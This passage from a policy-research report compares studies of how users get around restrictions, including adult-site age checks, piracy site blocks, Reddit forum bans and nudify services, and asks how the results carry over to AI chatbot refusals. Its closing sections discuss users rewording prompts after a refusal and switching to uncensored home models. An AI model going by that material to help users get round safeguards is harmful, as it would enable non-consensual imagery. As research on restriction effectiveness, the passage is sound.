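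Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the law mainly moved activity from one site to another. Their data fit that less well than the conclusion suggests, because the increases are too large. According to an earlier study that they cite, 1,880 people had ever posted on the closed site, with 48,734 posts between them. Over its seven years, that is about 134 posts a week. Website A alone gained more than five times as many. Over the 23 weeks after April 28, it also gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors than predicted, so even if everyone who had ever posted on the closed site had moved to Website A, they could not account for the increase. (Some people may be in that total twice, because anyone who had been silent for two months counted as newly active again.)

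The increase on Website A began in mid-March, seven weeks before the other site closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users were anticipating the American law or reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, whose first deadline for websites fell on March 16. Some of the closed site's visitors, who far outnumbered its contributors, may also have started posting after the move.

Better tools are another plausible cause. Alibaba published its technical report on Wan, a video generation model, in March 2025. Easier video generation would have increased posts in the sections for fakes, but not much in the ordinary pornographic sections. The synthetic control estimate for the law and the closure would then have included that increase.

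The study is good evidence that the closure and the law did not reduce total activity on these sites, at least in the first five months. The researchers also saw no sign that the sites were taking material down. The study is weaker evidence that the closure moved people, because it can't show what activity would have been if the site had stayed open. It also doesn't test the law at full strength, because President Trump signed the act only on May 19. Website A had no formal way to request a removal and apparently had little intention of complying.

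### "Nudify" services

A teenager refused by a mainstream chatbot is more likely to turn to a nudify service than to run a model at home, because the service requires no installation. These services are also often cheap, and Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six cents an image.

It would therefore help to know whether fewer people visit these services after a ban, a lawsuit or the loss of a supplier. Graphika's estimate of 24 million visitors covers one month in 2023, and there seem to be no published figures for the same services before and after such an event. Outsiders also have trouble collecting data. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that the problem of non-consensual AI images on X extends well beyond Grok, and reports that X blocked his group AlgorithmWatch's research on it.

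The services depend on companies that could refuse to deal with them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an audit of 85 of these sites, which found that they relied on mainstream firms for hosting, sign-in and payment. American state attorneys general have written to payment firms about the sites.

Cutting off a supplier can have an effect, since the large deepfake site closed when it lost one. But a service with paying customers has a strong reason to find a replacement, as Civitai did when it lost card payments in May 2025 and turned to cryptocurrency. Changing the payment method may keep committed customers but lose others, such as teenagers who have only a bank card.

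## Restrictions on adult sites, piracy and forums: what was measured

Nobody has yet tracked people across AI services before and after a restriction and compared them with people who did not face it. Researchers have come much closer with older online restrictions, such as age checks on pornography sites, blocks on film piracy and bans on hostile forums. Their results provide numbers for the displacement formula, in which remaining use is c + d × k. Here c is the share that gets round the restriction, d is the share that moves elsewhere, and k is how much the movers then use compared with before.

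### Age checks on adult sites

By May 2026, 25 US states had passed laws requiring pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest such site, blocked all visitors from nearly all of those states. XVideos, a rival based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed open. Someone in Texas who wanted Pornhub could use a VPN (a service that makes a computer appear to be somewhere else), move to XVideos or stop watching pornography.

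*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) measured the response to age-verification laws in Google searches. It used synthetic control, comparing each state that had a law with a prediction built from states that had none. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used the same method on deepfake sites.

Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than predicted, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher and searches for VPNs 23.6% higher. Lang and colleagues had published their hypotheses in advance, and they reran the analysis in 3,200 variations. Nearly all of the estimates for the two sites were in the same direction as the main results, as were 80.9% of those for VPNs.

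The percentage changes were similar in size, but Pornhub had started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so the rise for XVideos made up for only about a third of what Pornhub lost. If Pornhub had 300 searches and XVideos 100 before the changes, they would have about 147 and 148 afterwards, and the total would fall from 400 to 295, or by 26%.

The real drop in viewing was probably smaller. Google locates searches by internet address, so a Texan who switches on a VPN disappears from the Texas figures and seems to have stopped. If the VPN places that person in one of the comparison states, the measured gap widens further.

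*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses data from 554,866 computers and phones whose owners had joined a tracking panel. The tracking software records visits even when a VPN is running, and the VPN does not change the owner's registered location. The study compares devices in 15 states that lost access to Pornhub or introduced age checks with devices in states where neither had yet happened, from 16 weeks before each change to eight weeks after.

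Of the time people had spent on the complying sites among the top 25, about 59% stayed there, 21% moved to sites that ignored the law and 21% stopped. In the formula, c is about 0.59 and d × k about 0.21, so 80% of the use remains. The complying sites had accounted for only about half of viewing time on the top 25 sites, so total viewing time fell by about 10% on those 25 and by 8% across all adult sites.

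Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift towards smaller adult sites, although critics of these laws warn that they drive people to more dangerous parts of the internet. The study's data covered visits to more than 200,000 of these smaller sites. Almost all the time that shifted to other sites went to XVideos and its sister site, XNXX.

The figure for c is less certain than it looks, because the researchers could not observe VPN use directly and inferred it from the viewing time that continued. Pornhub kept 46% of its viewing time and, by subtraction, the other complying sites kept about 78% of theirs. Some of those sites let people in after an age check, so part of that time came from adults complying with the law. Brown and colleagues also checked some sites' compliance only in May 2026, after their data ended in December 2024, so a few sites may not yet have had restrictions during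 the study. Pornhub's 46% is probably the better guide to how many people got round a real block.

The panel doesn't record private browsing, which many people use for pornography. Computers make up 87% of its devices, while Pornhub reports that about 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. The panel also doesn't include anyone under 18, the group the laws are meant to protect. The indirect evidence about minors conflicts. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, but viewing fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without.

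Eight weeks may also be too short to see where people end up. In December 2020, after Visa and Mastercard stopped processing its payments, Pornhub's owner deleted every video from unverified uploaders, about 80% of its collection. Madio, Mitchell and colleagues found that the company lost between 37% and 51% of its visits. Other sites gained slowly, but within six months they had probably absorbed all the lost visits. Many of those visits went to barely regulated sites that were often malicious. For the visits Pornhub lost, d × k was therefore close to 1.

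Pornhub's removal of videos is the nearest parallel to Stable Diffusion 2, since the company kept the service running but took out much of what people came for. Unlike Stable Diffusion's users, Pornhub's visitors could not keep the old version, so they left. A VPN could not help them, because the videos were gone for everyone. The study used total traffic figures, though, so some of the growth on other sites could have come from people who had never used Pornhub.

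### Blocking one piracy site or many

British courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites in three waves, which differed mainly in how many sites they covered. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied all three.

| | May 2012 | November 2013 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | 19 | 53 |
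| Visits to piracy sites left open | Rose | Fell for file-storage sites, no fall for torrent sites | Fell |
| Visits to VPN sites | Rose | Rose | No clear change |
| Use of paid streaming by people who had used the blocked sites | No lasting change | Up 8% | Up 7% to 12% |

The providers covered 98% of the market, which left no unblocked group of British users to compare against. Danaher and colleagues compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had hardly used them, reasoning that the block affected heavy users more. They had individual records for 24,620 people for 2014, but for the earlier waves the tracking company would release only totals for ten groups of users.

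They explain the difference between the waves by the effort of finding another site and learning to use it. When The Pirate Bay was blocked, most of its users already knew another site. After 19 or 53 sites were blocked at once, many people knew of nothing they trusted, and a paid service looked easier. In 2013 visits fell only at file-storage sites, which people had often reached through links on the blocked sites. This counts against the alternative explanation that a large block frightens people off piracy in general, because fear would also have reduced visits to torrent sites, where users swap files directly.

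The formula is harder to apply here because the data count visits, not films. The heaviest users of The Pirate Bay went from about 231 visits a month to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose from about 80 to 103. That would make c about 0.05 and d × k about 0.1, implying a large drop in piracy. *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), an earlier paper by the team, found that the 2012 block had only a small effect on total piracy. The visit counts may have missed copies of the blocked site at new addresses, and a person can download several films in one visit.

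The estimated fall in visits to unblocked sites in 2014 is also probably too large. Heavy users' visits were already declining before the block, and people selected for heavy use in three particular months would tend to visit less afterward anyway. Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of the fall. They are more confident in the rise in paid streaming, but it was small in absolute terms, at about one extra session per affected person every four to six months.

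Removing the source of pirated files worked better than blocking one route to them. When US authorities shut down Megaupload, which stored a huge collection of pirated files, digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5% to 8.5%. The closure of Kino.to, a popular German site that only linked to files stored elsewhere, led others to open new linking sites in its place. Danaher and colleagues cite both cases from earlier studies, including one of their own.

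The film industry's trade association gives money to the research centre at Carnegie Mellon University where the team works. Danaher says the arrangement guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, which reports on a 2024 follow-up. The team's finding that a single block failed was unwelcome to the industry, which counts in the team's favour.

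### Banned communities

Reddit banned several forums for harassment in 2015. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) found that the members who stayed on the site used far less hate speech afterwards, and that attempts to restart the forums under new names failed. The study covered only Reddit, so it gives no value for d.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The study used 120 days of posts from before and after each move.

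| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People posting on Reddit, before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People posting on the new site, after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Posts on Reddit, before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Posts on the new site, after | 2.67 million | 411,000 |
| Estimated drop in daily posts at the move | 55% | 73% |

One new site had at most 48% as many posters as the old forum, and the other had at most 13%. Some of those posters were newcomers. Most people who had posted on Reddit did not post on their forum's new site, at least in the first four months.

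The estimated drops of 55% and 73% are breaks from the earlier trend at the time of the move. Over the whole 120 days, the total number of posts fell by only about 10% for r/The_Donald and rose by about 15% for r/Incels, so activity must have recovered. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think the protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 explain much of the recovery on the Trump site. r/Incels had been growing quickly, so it might have had even more posts if Reddit had left it open. Even so, if the newcomers' posts count as displaced use, d × k was about 0.9 for r/The_Donald and 1.15 for r/Incels.

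A minority of people could produce so much of the activity because they had been the busiest members. The researchers found 8,651 usernames on both r/The_Donald and its successor. These accounts were 11% of r/The_Donald's posters but had written about 37% of its posts.

The typical matched account posted about 43% less on the new Trump site than it had on Reddit, and the typical one from r/Incels posted about 31% less after moving, so k was below 1 for both groups. The researchers could not match the names of around 80% of posters on the new Trump site, who were either newcomers or old members using new names.

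The evidence on whether users became more extreme after moving differs between the two communities. On the Trump site, software rated about 3% of posts mentioning favourite targets such as "leftists" as toxic, up from about 2% before the move. Members also used "we" and "they" more, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that group identity was hardening. Toxicity did not change significantly on the Incels site. Members of both communities mentioned their favourite targets less often right after the move, so the amount of abuse may not have risen even on the Trump site, where its tone got worse.

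### Filtering that nobody notices

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials of 100,000 users each on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. These trials have the strongest design of any study here because they assigned the restriction at random. In the first, in 2022, the filter could hide a comment only after a member had reported it. Most people had seen the comment by then, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

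Neither filter changed how often people visited, how much they read or wrote, or how many offensive posts they made. Nothing suggests that anyone moved to other sites, though the researchers did not follow users there. One would expect this result when nobody had asked for the hidden material.

Grüning and Katsaros argue that the stronger second filter rules out the objection that the first was too weak to matter. Their argument is only partly convincing because offensive posts were rare. In the second trial, about one in 1,700 posts that users without the filter saw was offensive. Removing nearly all offensive posts made little difference to what most people read, so the trial can't show what would happen on a site full of abuse.

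In a Facebook study, deleting a comment and notifying its author made that person less likely to post similar comments, while hiding the comment without notice had no effect. An AI model's refusal is more like the notice, since the user knows immediately that the request wasn't allowed. A vaguer answer is more like hiding the comment, so it may also do little to change what people ask for.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

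The effort of finding an alternative matters in much the same way for AI. If one chatbot refuses something that other popular chatbots allow, its users are in the same position as The Pirate Bay's users in 2012, and many will already know where to go. If all the well-known chatbots refuse, users have to find an unfamiliar service and decide whether to trust it. Erotic role-play is closer to the first case because many companion apps offer it, while help with a biological weapon is closer to the second.

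Habit also delays switching. Madio and colleagues found that after Pornhub deleted its unverified videos, a smaller share of visits came from people going straight to a site and a larger share came from search engines and sites that collect links. Opening ChatGPT is a similar habit, and breaking it could take months. A study that covered only the first few weeks after a chatbot tightened its rules would probably undercount the users who leave.

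Organised groups move more easily than individuals. The leaders of r/The_Donald had built a replacement site months before they needed it and advertised it at the top of the forum. The hobbyists who saved thousands of models after Civitai banned recreations of real people were organised in a similar way. Most people are alone when a chatbot refuses their request, and nobody directs them to an alternative.

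### Where it breaks down

A website block applies each time someone tries to visit, and film pirates have to search again for each new film. Someone who downloads an uncensored model has to find it only once, and can then generate any number of stories or images offline. Neither a court order to internet providers nor a closure like Megaupload's can stop this, because the files are already on many private computers.

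XVideos is free, looks much like Pornhub and opens in seconds, while running an uncensored AI model at home takes more effort and the model is usually weaker than the hosted one it replaces. The share of people who switch to a home model is therefore probably lower than the adult-site figures suggest. Those figures are a better guide to how many people switch to another hosted service with looser rules.

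Getting round a restriction is also less reliable with AI. A VPN gives full access to Pornhub every time, while a reworded prompt may work once and fail the next day. In the chat logs Kireyev studied, most people sent no further messages in the conversation after a refusal. The value of c for age checks, around a half, is therefore a poor estimate for chatbots.

The largest difference between these sites and AI is that AI makes new material. A viewer who moves from Pornhub to XVideos watches a video that already existed, while someone who moves to a nudify app after a chatbot refuses them creates a new image of a new victim. They can also make images for other people, as the makers did on the request forum that Cui and colleagues studied. Even if a restriction on AI stopped nearly everyone from making such images themselves, people could still get them from a few skilled makers who had moved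 to unrestricted tools.
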